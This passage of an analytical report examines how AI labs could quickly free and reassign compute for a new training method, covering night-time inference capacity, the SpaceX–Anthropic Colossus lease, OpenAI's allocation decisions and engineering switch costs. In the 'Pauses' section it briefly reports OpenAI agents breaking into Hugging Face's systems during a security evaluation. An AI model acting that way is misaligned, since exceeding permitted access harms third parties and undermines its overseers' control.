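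If a lab used 500,000 chips for inference and had the same daily pattern, an average of 92,000 would be free. The largest American labs probably have a flatter pattern because they have customers in most time zones, but their demand still varies over the day. Anthropic lowered Claude Code limits for some subscribers at peak hours until May 2026, when it ended the practice as it announced new capacity from SpaceX.

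These chips are free only at night because they are needed to serve users during the day. They suit evaluations, small experiments and generating training data, all of which can stop and start. A large training run could save its progress every morning and resume at night, but at eight hours a day it would take three times as long, plus the time for daily restarts. A lab that has just discovered an important method might accept this delay for a first test, but would use other chips for the main run.

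Quiet hours also stop being spare capacity once a lab fills them with other work. DeepSeek was already running research at night, so a new method would have displaced some of it. It also offered customers a night discount, which moves some demand into those hours. A lab that uses all its capacity has none to spare for a new method, but its daily practice in moving chips between inference and research might be more useful than having some.

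### Orders larger than the need

Meta is the best-known case of a company with more chips than it had planned uses for. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described this in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2022, Meta was expanding Reels, its short-video service, to catch up with TikTok. Until then, its apps had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user followed, perhaps thousands of candidates. To recommend videos from strangers, Meta had to choose among hundreds of millions, and it didn't have enough GPUs to train the models for this as fast as it wanted. Zuckerberg decided that the company should never be in that position again, so he had it order twice as many GPUs as it needed for Reels and the other feeds.

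He didn't know what the second half would be for, but he expected it to involve training large models, probably for recommending content. Meta already had the chips on order when language models became the priority, and by 2024 it was training Llama 3, a language model, on roughly 20,000 of its own GPUs.

Meta bought hardware before it knew what the use would be, and later found one. In the recent history of the large labs, this is the closest match to the old scenarios of idle hardware. But Meta didn't discover language models. The hardware gave it a faster start in a field that others were leading. Zuckerberg attributed the decision to having been behind on Reels.

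A company can keep a reserve like this for as long as it is willing to pay for it, which is usually not long. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 100,000 chips free for a year costs about $1.75 billion. Any team with a plausible project can argue that its results would be worth more than leaving the chips idle, and outside customers will also pay for the time. The largest companies may have become more willing to over-order since 2022 because they expect to find a use for whatever they buy, but for the same reason they quickly put the extra chips to work.

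### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026, SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. xAI had built the site in 2024, and SpaceX got it by acquiring xAI in February 2026. Anthropic said it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month.

The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX filed for its stock-market listing. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity was still growing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title. The agreements also cover part of a newer site, Colossus II. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites,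 SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, puts the number of GPUs across the sites at about 325,000. With 730 hours in an average month, the full fee works out as follows:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) = $5.27 per chip-hour

Dividing by the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 alone would give $7.78, which is too high because Anthropic's payment also covers the other chips.

For comparison, Epoch AI's researchers assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour when they estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5. Hardware explains much of the difference, since many of the leased chips are faster than an H100. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the remaining 105,000 chips are GB200s, each with about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, the whole lease covers around 560,000 H100-equivalents and costs about $3 per H100-equivalent-hour. That would be a high price, but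 not an extortionate one for capacity that was ready within weeks. Shortly afterward, Google agreed to pay much more, $920 million a month for about 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs, or $11.46 per chip-hour. Even if all of those chips are as fast as GB200s, Google pays about $4.60 per H100-equivalent-hour.

SpaceX's filing presents the lease of its chips as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Ludlow (2026), in the Bloomberg article *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, gives a fuller explanation from people familiar with the matter. The company had planned to train its most advanced models on three data centers working together. Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two, and messages between the sites took too long, a problem that its aging network made worse.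 It also had a mix of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and some older ones, whereas the other sites used mainly Blackwell. In a run across all three sites, the fast chips would have spent much of their time waiting for the slow ones. SpaceX could have kept trying to fix these problems, but it decided that the site was worth more to another company.

Most likely, some of the chips in Memphis were idle, others were doing low-value work, and SpaceX moved the work it cared about to Colossus II. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX had no surplus capacity, only a data center it couldn't make work for its own models. That is slightly too strong, because the site could presumably have trained smaller models by itself or served users. But SpaceX had little reason to keep the whole site for such work, since Grok earned much less than its competitors' models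 and SpaceX's AI business lost about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The internal memo that put xAI's MFU at about 11% also suggests that the company was already struggling to use its hardware efficiently before the lease.

The distance between the sites mattered much less for Anthropic because it planned to use the capacity mainly for inference. Copies of a model run independently during inference, so slow chips in one copy don't delay the others. Anthropic also had long experience of running Claude on different hardware, including Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It could therefore make good use of the machines to serve its customers, even though they were nearly useless for the other company's largest training run. If a new method relies heavily on inference, as reinforcement learning does, an old and poorly connected cluster might handle a large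 part of its computation.

Anthropic got these chips sooner than it could have got almost any others, because they were already installed, powered and connected, which are the slow steps in adding capacity. It expected the capacity at Colossus 1 within the month, and its co-founder Tom Brown said it would add GB200s at Colossus II throughout June. Anthropic therefore planned to go from announcement to full use in less than two months, whereas building a data center takes one to two years. The whole process took somewhat longer than this suggests, because the negotiations came before the announcement.

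SpaceX can get its leased capacity back because, under the terms in its filing, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. It told investors that it could reassign the capacity to its own projects if necessary. In a Reuters story published by The Standard as *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, instead called the deal a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The filing contains no mention of six months. Musk added that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back if compute became very tight, and that it would give Anthropic a reasonable time to leave. He also wrote on X that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the press release.

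If SpaceX had discovered a much better training method the day after it signed, it would have waited 90 days for the leased chips under the terms in the filing, or about 270 days under Musk's terms. Even the shorter wait would have deprived the new method of 29 million chip-days, nearly ten times what the invented lab needed for its whole run. SpaceX would also have given up $1.25 billion a month to get back a badly connected site with mixed chips. If the method needed one large machine, SpaceX would have done better to start at Colossus II and let Anthropic keep the leased chips.

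The 90-day clause also lets SpaceX's customers leave if they find cheaper compute, as Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management, pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If a tenant left, SpaceX would have several hundred thousand unrented chips on three months' notice, whether or not it had a use for them.

### Pauses

Labs sometimes stop work they have chips for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning of its latest models for deployment for two weeks, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

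A pause like this can free a lot of compute. If the halted training had used 10% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, a two-week pause would have freed about 2.4 million H100-days. At an MFU of 10%, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, that is around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to common estimates for the training of GPT-4. The 10% share of the fleet is only an illustration. The run on hold is a different case, because chips reserved for a run that hadn't started may still have been doing other work.

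In two weeks, a lab can run many experiments or generate a lot of data, and other teams at a lab short of compute would want the chips immediately. A long run under a new method would take more than two weeks, so the lab would have to keep the paused work on hold even after it could resume.

The reason for a pause also limits what the lab can do with the chips. OpenAI stopped because it had found that its agents could behave dangerously. A lab with that worry could use the chips for pretraining or for customers, but it would have little excuse for using them to make a much stronger system quickly, especially if the new method were another form of reinforcement learning. In contrast, if a lab paused because of a technical failure, such as a run that stopped improving, its managers would be looking for a better use for the free chips.

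### The outside market

A lab that doesn't have enough chips can look for more elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the largest fleets probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 20% to 30% of the world total, and the labs inside Google and Meta for about 15%.

The estimate depends on how many chips were running. The institute's median figures for each of the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's compute if 16 million were running and just over half if 12 million were. That leaves about 6 to 10 million outside the five labs, or roughly three to six times OpenAI's fleet.

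These chips are already in use. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs a large share of its own to choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook. Smaller developers train language models, many companies run models that others have published, and researchers use the chips for work on images, biology and robotics. A lab that rents these chips displaces this work, and it can do so quickly only by paying more than the current user.

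Cloud companies allow reservations at short notice, but only for modest amounts of compute. Epoch AI gives the examples of Amazon, which at first let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks, and Google, which let them reserve up to 1,024 TPUs between six hours and three days ahead. A thousand rented chips would finish the job in two months for the hypothetical method that needed 60,000 chip-days, so a discoverer whose method used that little compute would hardly need a frontier lab's fleet. The 3-million-chip-day method would take more than eight years on the same thousand chips.

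Larger amounts require a deal with an owner, and prices in 2026 show that demand for such deals was high. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between the start of the year and May. Epoch AI considers rapid buying by Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Anthropic's $5 billion in spending on short-term contracts in the third quarter also suggests rapid buying. At the full fee, the SpaceX lease alone would come to $3.75 billion a quarter, which is three-quarters of that spending if Anthropic counts the lease among those contracts.

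A lab can therefore still rent hundreds of thousands of chips within weeks, if an owner has them installed and is willing to part with them. At the $5.27 per chip-hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX, 100,000 chips would cost about $380 million for a month. That is small next to a frontier lab's compute budget, and would be easy to justify for a method with a tenfold advantage. The difficulty is finding a seller. Meta may be one. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Reuters reported that Meta was negotiating to lease Anthropic computing power worth up to $10 billion over two years, which would be about 108,000 chips at SpaceX's price. But a lab that discovered its method after Anthropic had signed for those chips would be too late to rent them.

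The companies leasing out compute are also increasingly competitors. SpaceX and Meta both develop frontier models, and a lab that rents from them reveals at least how badly it wants compute. If they suspected a breakthrough, they might refuse to lease at any ordinary price and use the chips to look for it themselves.

The frontier labs may eventually outgrow the supply of compute they could rent from others. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If they split that 80% evenly, each has 40% of the world's AI compute, and other owners have the remaining 20%. A lab that made a discovery then could increase its compute by half at most, even if every owner except its main rival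 rented it everything they had.

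## Who reassigns the chips inside a lab, and how quickly

A lab that can't rent enough chips in time has to take them from its own projects, and somebody has to decide which projects. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because its president often talks about these decisions and people close to a team that lost out have talked to the press.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that top management splits the company's compute between research and products, and the heads of research divide the research share among projects. When a project needs more chips at short notice, he said, a small team finds them by spotting other projects that are winding down.

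A year later, Brockman told a Bloomberg podcast that allocating compute was the hardest problem at OpenAI, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). He said he tries to do as little of it as possible, and that "Mark or Jakob" decide where the research compute goes. He presumably meant Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. R&D used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a researcher with a new method may have to convince only two people to get a very large number of chips.

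If the method needs more chips than research has, the request goes to top management. CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není* reports that Brockman now runs both OpenAI's product side and its computing infrastructure, which together have almost 1,500 employees. He could therefore release chips from ChatGPT, but he is also responsible for ChatGPT's success, which might make him slower to agree. Once he agrees, he has few other people to persuade.

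Chips from projects that are winding down are the easiest to reassign, because nobody has to stop other work to free them. But the small team can hand out only the chips that come free. If OpenAI's research jobs resemble those in the Shanghai clusters, a few chips come free all the time, but a block of tens of thousands rarely does.

For larger reassignments, managers need to know which projects matter least. Chen has described ranking about 300 projects. Such a list takes work to compile, but it speeds up later decisions because managers have already compared the projects when somebody asks for chips.

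OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 300 projects shared half of them equally, each would have about 2,900. One project could then run the hypothetical method that needed 60,000 chip-days in three weeks on its own chips, so nobody would have to reassign any. The method that needed 3 million chip-days would take the same project almost three years.

Real projects get very unequal shares of the chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the first time it had used so many for one model, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*. A run that size takes dozens of times the average project's share, so most of the other projects must have far fewer than 2,900 chips.

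In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. The procedure may have changed since then. With a quarterly budget and no flex compute, a discovery would wait about 45 days on average for the next meeting.

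The invented lab with 100,000 chips had the much stronger system on day 100 because it stopped a large run immediately. If it had waited 45 days for a meeting and its engineers had begun their 30 days of work only afterward, the system would have been ready on about day 143. If they had done that work during the wait, it would have been ready on about day 114. A lab can therefore avoid most of the delay by letting engineers prepare before anyone has promised them the chips.

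### Research chips for image generation

In March 2025, OpenAI launched a new image generator that went viral, and the company did not have enough compute to keep up with demand. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes a video that OpenAI posted at the end of the year. In it, Brockman said the company made "some very painful decisions" to move "a bunch of compute" from research to serving users, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present".

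The lab probably moved the chips within days, or a few weeks at most, because users who wanted to make pictures would not wait for the next quarterly budget. Each extra copy of the image model could start as soon as a few chips were free, which also made a quick move easier.

"A bunch" is not a specific number, but losing even a modest share of the fleet would have seriously hurt research. If OpenAI's fleet grew at its usual rate, it had roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. Moving a tenth of them for a month would have taken about 1.7 million chip-days from research, more than half of what the invented lab needs for its whole run.

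Brockman had a reason to make the story sound painful, because OpenAI was defending enormous spending on data centers and a shortage of chips for research helps justify it. Gizmodo took the video partly as an excuse for falling behind competitors. Still, Brockman was admitting that his company had weakened its own research, which he seems unlikely to have made up.

A lab with a new method would usually want to move chips the other way, from users to research, and this episode is not evidence that OpenAI would do that as quickly. Within hours, OpenAI could measure the demand for images by counting the requests it could not serve, but the benefit of a new training method is a forecast by the people who want the chips. Users would also notice the same day if OpenAI took chips from them, whereas they may never notice a delayed experiment.

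OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can also change priorities at short notice. When Google's Gemini 3 drew wide attention in late 2025, he declared a "code red", and OpenAI pushed out a new model. Here too, the pressure was public and came from outside the company.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in March 2026. The following month, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the technology journalist Kantrowitz asked Brockman about the decision, suggesting that OpenAI had been winning among consumers and had chosen to shift toward business. Brockman answered that OpenAI could not pursue every use of AI and had prioritized two, a personal assistant that knows its user and an AI that can carry out hard tasks. He said OpenAI did not have enough compute even for those two.

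Sora also had a technical disadvantage. Brockman called its models incredible but said they belonged to a different branch of the technology from the GPT series, OpenAI's main line of language models. Work on one branch does little for the other, so OpenAI had to support each one separately. Image generation and speech survived because they run on the GPT architecture, even though image generation looks much more like Sora than like a chatbot to users.

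OpenAI gave up the Sora video product but kept at least part of the research behind it, which Brockman said would continue for robotics. The freed compute was to go to the GPT series. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one branch, and Brockman said "absolutely, yes".

Published estimates of Sora's daily cost differ widely, so it is hard to say how many chips this freed. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million a day pays for about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and $10 million a day pays for about 208,000, or 12%. Freeing 1% of the fleet would help a few research teams, while freeing 12% would be enough to train a flagship model. Some of the chips presumably stayed with the robotics work in either case.

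A lab can't shut down a video service overnight without angering its users, who need time to save their work. Businesses that have built the model into their own products need longer. During the notice period, the lab can shut down copies of the model as traffic falls, which frees chips gradually. If it needs the chips sooner, it can limit how many videos each user makes.

Sora's example suggests that good results may not be enough to secure compute for a new method. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the effects of the steps in producing a model multiply, so better pretraining makes all the later steps easier. A new method that improves one of those steps benefits everything OpenAI builds on the GPT series, so many teams have a reason to support it. But a method that needs a different kind of model has to justify its compute on its own, as Sora had to.

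### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got much less in the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

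All these sources were anonymous and may have sympathized with the team. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike wrote publicly after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the central claim.

The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If its fleet was already growing at its later rate, it had about 50,000 in July, though the compute it had "secured" may have included chips still on order. If we take 50,000 as a rough base, 20% a year would have given the team 10,000 chips throughout, and 5% a year would have given it 2,500. On the last reading, it could have had 500 chips for three years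 and 8,500 in the fourth, so OpenAI could not have broken its promise before 2026 as long as the team still existed.

Because the promise referred to compute secured by July 2023, keeping it would have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's fleet each year. Ten thousand chips were a fifth of the fleet assumed for that date, but would have been less than 3% of the fleet at the end of 2024 and 0.6% a year later. The team was asking for the chips when they made up the largest share of the fleet. If managers had handed them over only when they became easy to spare, the team would have waited a year or more.

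Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, staff rebelled, and Altman returned. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about compute, and he never went back to work at OpenAI. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, since the team may have been short of compute from the start and then lost more arguments without Sutskever.

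The lack of chips limited the research. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a source said that the team could not carry out its more ambitious ideas. It needed more compute to produce the results that might have persuaded managers to give it more.

The comparison with a better training method is imperfect because Superalignment was not offering OpenAI a stronger model or a new product. OpenAI would probably be more receptive to a team that could credibly promise either. Its attitude to safety work may also have changed. According to 卜, Brockman said in September 2026 that a large amount of compute for Astra had gone into safety and alignment. But the case shows that the company's public promise was not enough to secure chips for a team when the company's managers preferred other uses.

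### Google's order of priority

Google has described its choices in less detail. In an October 2026 interview covered in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google's cloud business always gives up some short-term revenue because Google reserves compute for developing frontier AI. Cloud revenue had just grown 82% in a quarter, and Google could have earned more by renting out more chips.

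Google loses money this way, but it avoids most of the disruption because a customer who never got the chips has no product running on them to shut down. The rule also means that researchers at Google DeepMind don't have to argue with the cloud business each time they need more chips. They would still have to compete with each other, and Pichai said that Google's researchers have limits on compute too.

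He thinks some of those limits are useful because they push researchers to find more efficient algorithms. An executive who can't give his researchers everything they want has a reason to say this, but it is plausible. If he is right, a shortage of chips makes researchers more likely to discover a better method, but it also makes the method harder to use quickly.

Planning for more compute can't fix the shortage in the short term. Pichai said that Google's compute today depends on decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry now wishes they had planned for twice as much.

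### How long a decision takes

A lab can move chips within hours only if it has planned the move in advance. DeepSeek shifts servers from inference to research every night because it has already decided which work to cut back and when. A researcher with a new method could get chips this quickly if the lab had a similar arrangement, such as a pool of low-priority jobs that the scheduler may stop at any time.

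An unplanned move of chips takes days or weeks if top managers want it. The image generator is the clearest example, and OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face is another. Brockman told the Bloomberg podcast that the company had slowed several runs and painfully overhauled its processes. In both cases, managers were reacting to an event that nobody in the company could dispute.

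Contested requests for compute take multiple quarters and may never succeed. The Superalignment team could in principle get compute faster through flex requests, but this didn't help because the people who approved them were not convinced. Most of the delay in such cases comes before the decision, while managers are still unsure or opposed. A new method is likely to face the same doubts at first, because only a few researchers will have seen the evidence on the day of the discovery.

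### Who loses chips first

Projects that are ending lose their chips first, and nobody objects. The next to lose out are projects that have asked for compute and not received it. Managers find it easier to refuse a request than to stop work that is under way, because refusing doesn't leave a run half-finished and the disappointed team may be small. Google's cloud customers and the Superalignment team were both in this group, though a cloud customer can go to another company.

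An existing project is most likely to lose its chips if it shares little with the lab's main models. OpenAI closed Sora even though it was a well-known public product. Research in general can also lose chips when users suddenly need more compute, because its benefits come later and a lab can postpone it without breaking a contract.

The next flagship model is probably the project best protected from losing its chips. In April 2026, Brockman described a model known internally as Spud, the planned base for OpenAI's later models, as the result of perhaps two years of research. A manager who stops a run like that delays everything that depends on it and disappoints hundreds of people. This is a problem for someone who needs chips for a new method, because such a run may hold the largest single block in the company. Taking the same number from small projects would require dozens or hundreds of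 separate decisions. Whether it would be better to stop the large run depends on how valuable its results would still be.

### What a new method has to prove

Encouraging early results don't count for much at a frontier lab. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the problem in his field is "too much opportunity". He said almost any mathematically sound idea can produce fairly good results with enough engineering and compute. If that is even roughly true, Chen and Pachocki see promising results from many of their projects, and a new method needs much stronger results to move up their list of priorities.

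Brockman also gave an example of evidence that does persuade him. A physicist who had worked on a problem for some time gave it to an OpenAI model, which solved it in 12 hours. Brockman concluded that OpenAI had to "double down" on such models, or even "triple down". The established line of research can produce this kind of evidence because it already has finished models that outsiders can try, while a new method has only small experiments until somebody assigns it enough chips for a large experiment.

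Researchers usually get around this by testing a method at increasing sizes. Suppose they want to test the invented 3-million-chip-day method at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full size before anyone commits to the whole run. Those tests would take 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 chip-days. A project with OpenAI's average share of 2,900 chips could do the smallest in about a day and the next in just over ten days, without asking anyone for more chips. It would need help with the largest, which would take more than three months on the same chips, or 30 days on 10,000.

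Ten thousand chips are little more than 1% of the R&D compute OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025. The heads of research could likely take that many from low-ranked projects, or the small team could collect them from projects that were ending. With prompt approval, all the tests would take about six weeks, plus the time to study the results. The discoverer would then need 100,000 chips for a month, about as many as OpenAI used for Astra, and would have to compete with the flagship model for them. By then, the researchers would have evidence from a run at a tenth of full size.

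A small project would have a harder time. With 290 chips instead of 2,900, the 3,000-chip-day test takes about ten days and the 30,000-chip-day test takes more than three months, so the researchers need extra chips while their evidence is still weak. How quickly OpenAI acts on a discovery may therefore depend a good deal on who makes it, because a senior researcher with a large allocation can produce strong evidence before asking for more chips, while a junior one has to find a sponsor first.

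## The engineering work of moving chips to a different job

After managers agree to give a method more chips, engineers still have to stop the old work on them and get the new work running. The hypothetical lab with 100,000 chips allowed 30 days for this when it stopped a run on 40,000 of them. Stopping the old run takes very little of that time, and most of it goes into making the new code run correctly and fast. How long that takes depends on which chips the lab reassigned and how similar the new method is to the old one.

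### Stopping the old run

During a training run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to continue later. It contains the parameters, running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, and the run's place in the data. A checkpoint typically takes roughly 12 to 16 bytes per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 GPUs. Its checkpoint would be about 5 to 6.5 terabytes, but each GPU would save only its own part, around 0.4 gigabytes at most.

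Labs need checkpoints mainly because large runs crash often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta caused 47 of them itself, for example to upgrade software or change the dataset. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each interruption wasted less than 17 minutes on average, including any progress lost since the last checkpoint. Automated systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from staff.

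Recovery has since improved at similar sizes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% effective training time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers achieved 95% to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, so restarting all the GPUs after each failure could leave only 44% of the time for training. When they timed the steps of a restart, they found that returning all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and getting them allocated again could take five minutes, though keeping a few spare machines ready avoids most of this. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000.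 The first training step then took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, partly because the software compiles code and loads data in advance. They propose restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the failure while the others keep training, which cuts the stall to three minutes and raises effective training time to 80%.

These times depend on specialist work that not every developer has done. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that opening the connections can take over 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, whereas Meta, using its own communication software, needed 17 seconds for eight times as many.

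Moving chips is easier than recovering from a crash because the lab stops the run only once and chooses when. Engineers can save a checkpoint just before stopping and lose almost no progress. If stopping took 10 minutes and restarting the old run later took another 10, the invented lab would lose about 560 chip-days on its 40,000 chips, or 0.02% of the chip-days the new method needs. Meta found that starting or stopping a large run can change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts at once, so the lab may have to wind the run down gradually.

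Starting a new job on the same chips takes longer than restarting an old one, but the machines from a stopped run are in good condition. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of several open models, notes that a new cluster is more likely to contain faulty GPUs and needs more maintenance and testing. Chips that have spent months in a large run have already had this maintenance and testing.

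### Which chips suit which job

Engineers divide the work of a large training run in several ways at once. They split individual calculations among neighboring chips, usually in one server, which must exchange results constantly over the fastest links. They place successive layers of the model on different groups of chips, which exchange results less often. They also run several copies of this arrangement on different data and combine the results at each step. Slower links hinder this last exchange the least.

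Distance matters a lot for the first kind of exchange. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a message in Meta's network takes 7 times as long between racks in the same zone as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. They therefore keep each copy of the model within one building and let only the final exchange cross to another. A lab can combine chips from neighboring buildings in this way if it has already built the network.

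Adding old chips to a cluster of new ones can slow it down. Suppose a lab has 10,000 old chips and 30,000 new ones that are each 2.5 times as fast. The new chips alone do the work of 75,000 old ones. If engineers add the old chips and give every chip an equal share of each step, the fast chips wait for the slow ones, and the whole cluster does the work of only 40,000 old chips. If they carefully match each chip's share to its speed, the cluster could approach 85,000, at most 13% more than the new chips alone. Even on identical chips, Meta's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

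Inference depends less on fast links between servers because copies of a model run independently, but the chips within one copy still need good links. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) found in tests of DeepSeek's V4 model that Nvidia racks with 72 closely linked GPUs did much better than servers with 8. Small experiments are similar to inference, since most fit within a single rack or a few servers.

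A lab can therefore switch a training cluster to inference or small experiments fairly easily if the software for them exists. It can also use inference chips for experiments or to generate training data. Moving inference chips to one large training run is hard, because they may be in different places, run at different speeds and lack a fast network between them. For example, SpaceX couldn't use Colossus 1 well for its largest training runs, but Anthropic could use it to serve customers.

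For someone who has discovered a new method and needs one large machine to run it, another training run is the best source of chips, even if the inference fleet is larger. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case, because scattered hardware can generate the model's attempts, but the chips that update the parameters need fast links between them.

Google's TPUs pass messages through neighboring chips instead of through switches, so the shape of a group also affects how well it runs a given job. Cloud customers used to set up a group of TPUs to match each job exactly. ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* summarizes a newer method, in which customers prepare small standard blocks in advance and combine them as needed, so jobs can start sooner.

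### Why new code starts slowly

A new method usually runs far below its eventual speed at first, even on the same chips. Most of the computation in AI training and inference runs as kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. Engineers have spent years tuning the kernels for common operations. When a method needs an operation that has no tuned kernel, the software often falls back on general-purpose code, which moves data in and out of memory more often than necessary and leaves the fastest parts of the chip idle.

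The measurements of DeepSeek V4 are unusually detailed because Shan and colleagues tested it from the day of its release in April 2026. On AMD's MI355X chip, the model at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers increased its throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mainly by replacing general-purpose code with specialized kernels. The gains were smaller on Nvidia's chips, where more of the software was ready. Throughput rose threefold in less than a week on the B300 and about 1.7-fold in six weeks on the B200.

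These figures are for inference by outsiders who had just received the model. A lab can start earlier, and its engineers can ask the inventors how the method works. But training code is usually harder to write, because it must also calculate how to change each parameter. A fivefold gain from tuning would not be unusual. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), engineers improved a generic kernel for one of the main operations in language models from 19.7% to 105.9% of the speed of the best existing version.

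Suppose the invented method needs 3 million chip-days with good code, but its first code is only a fifth as efficient. Without tuning, the run would need 15 million chip-days, which would take 42,000 chips almost a year. After 30 days of tuning, it would take about 70 days. Running the slow code on all 42,000 chips during those 30 days would shorten the later run by only 6 days.

A lab may as well leave the old run going for most of the engineering period, because a few hundred chips are enough to write and test kernels. It can stop the old run when the new code is nearly ready. Switching then mainly causes delay and takes engineers' time, with little lost chip time. The last days or weeks of testing need most of the cluster, because some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together.

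### Moving between chip types

If the available chips are of another type, engineers also have to port the code. An Nvidia GPU runs many small threads in parallel, while a TPU runs instructions in sequence and sends large blocks of numbers to dedicated matrix units. Amazon's Trainium has another design and its own software. Common tools such as PyTorch hide many of these differences, but *JAXBench* (2026), a set of tests for TPU kernels, points out that each new model architecture, number format and hardware generation needs new low-level code.

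For small projects, AI coding agents have made porting quick and cheap. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes how Claude moved ten research projects from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU. The median project took 1.88 hours of the agent's time and less than $10 in fees, and eight of the ten ended up doing what the original did. On average, a person had to intervene 2.4 times. Of 70 attempts to run the projects, 53 failed, and about half of those failures produced no error message.

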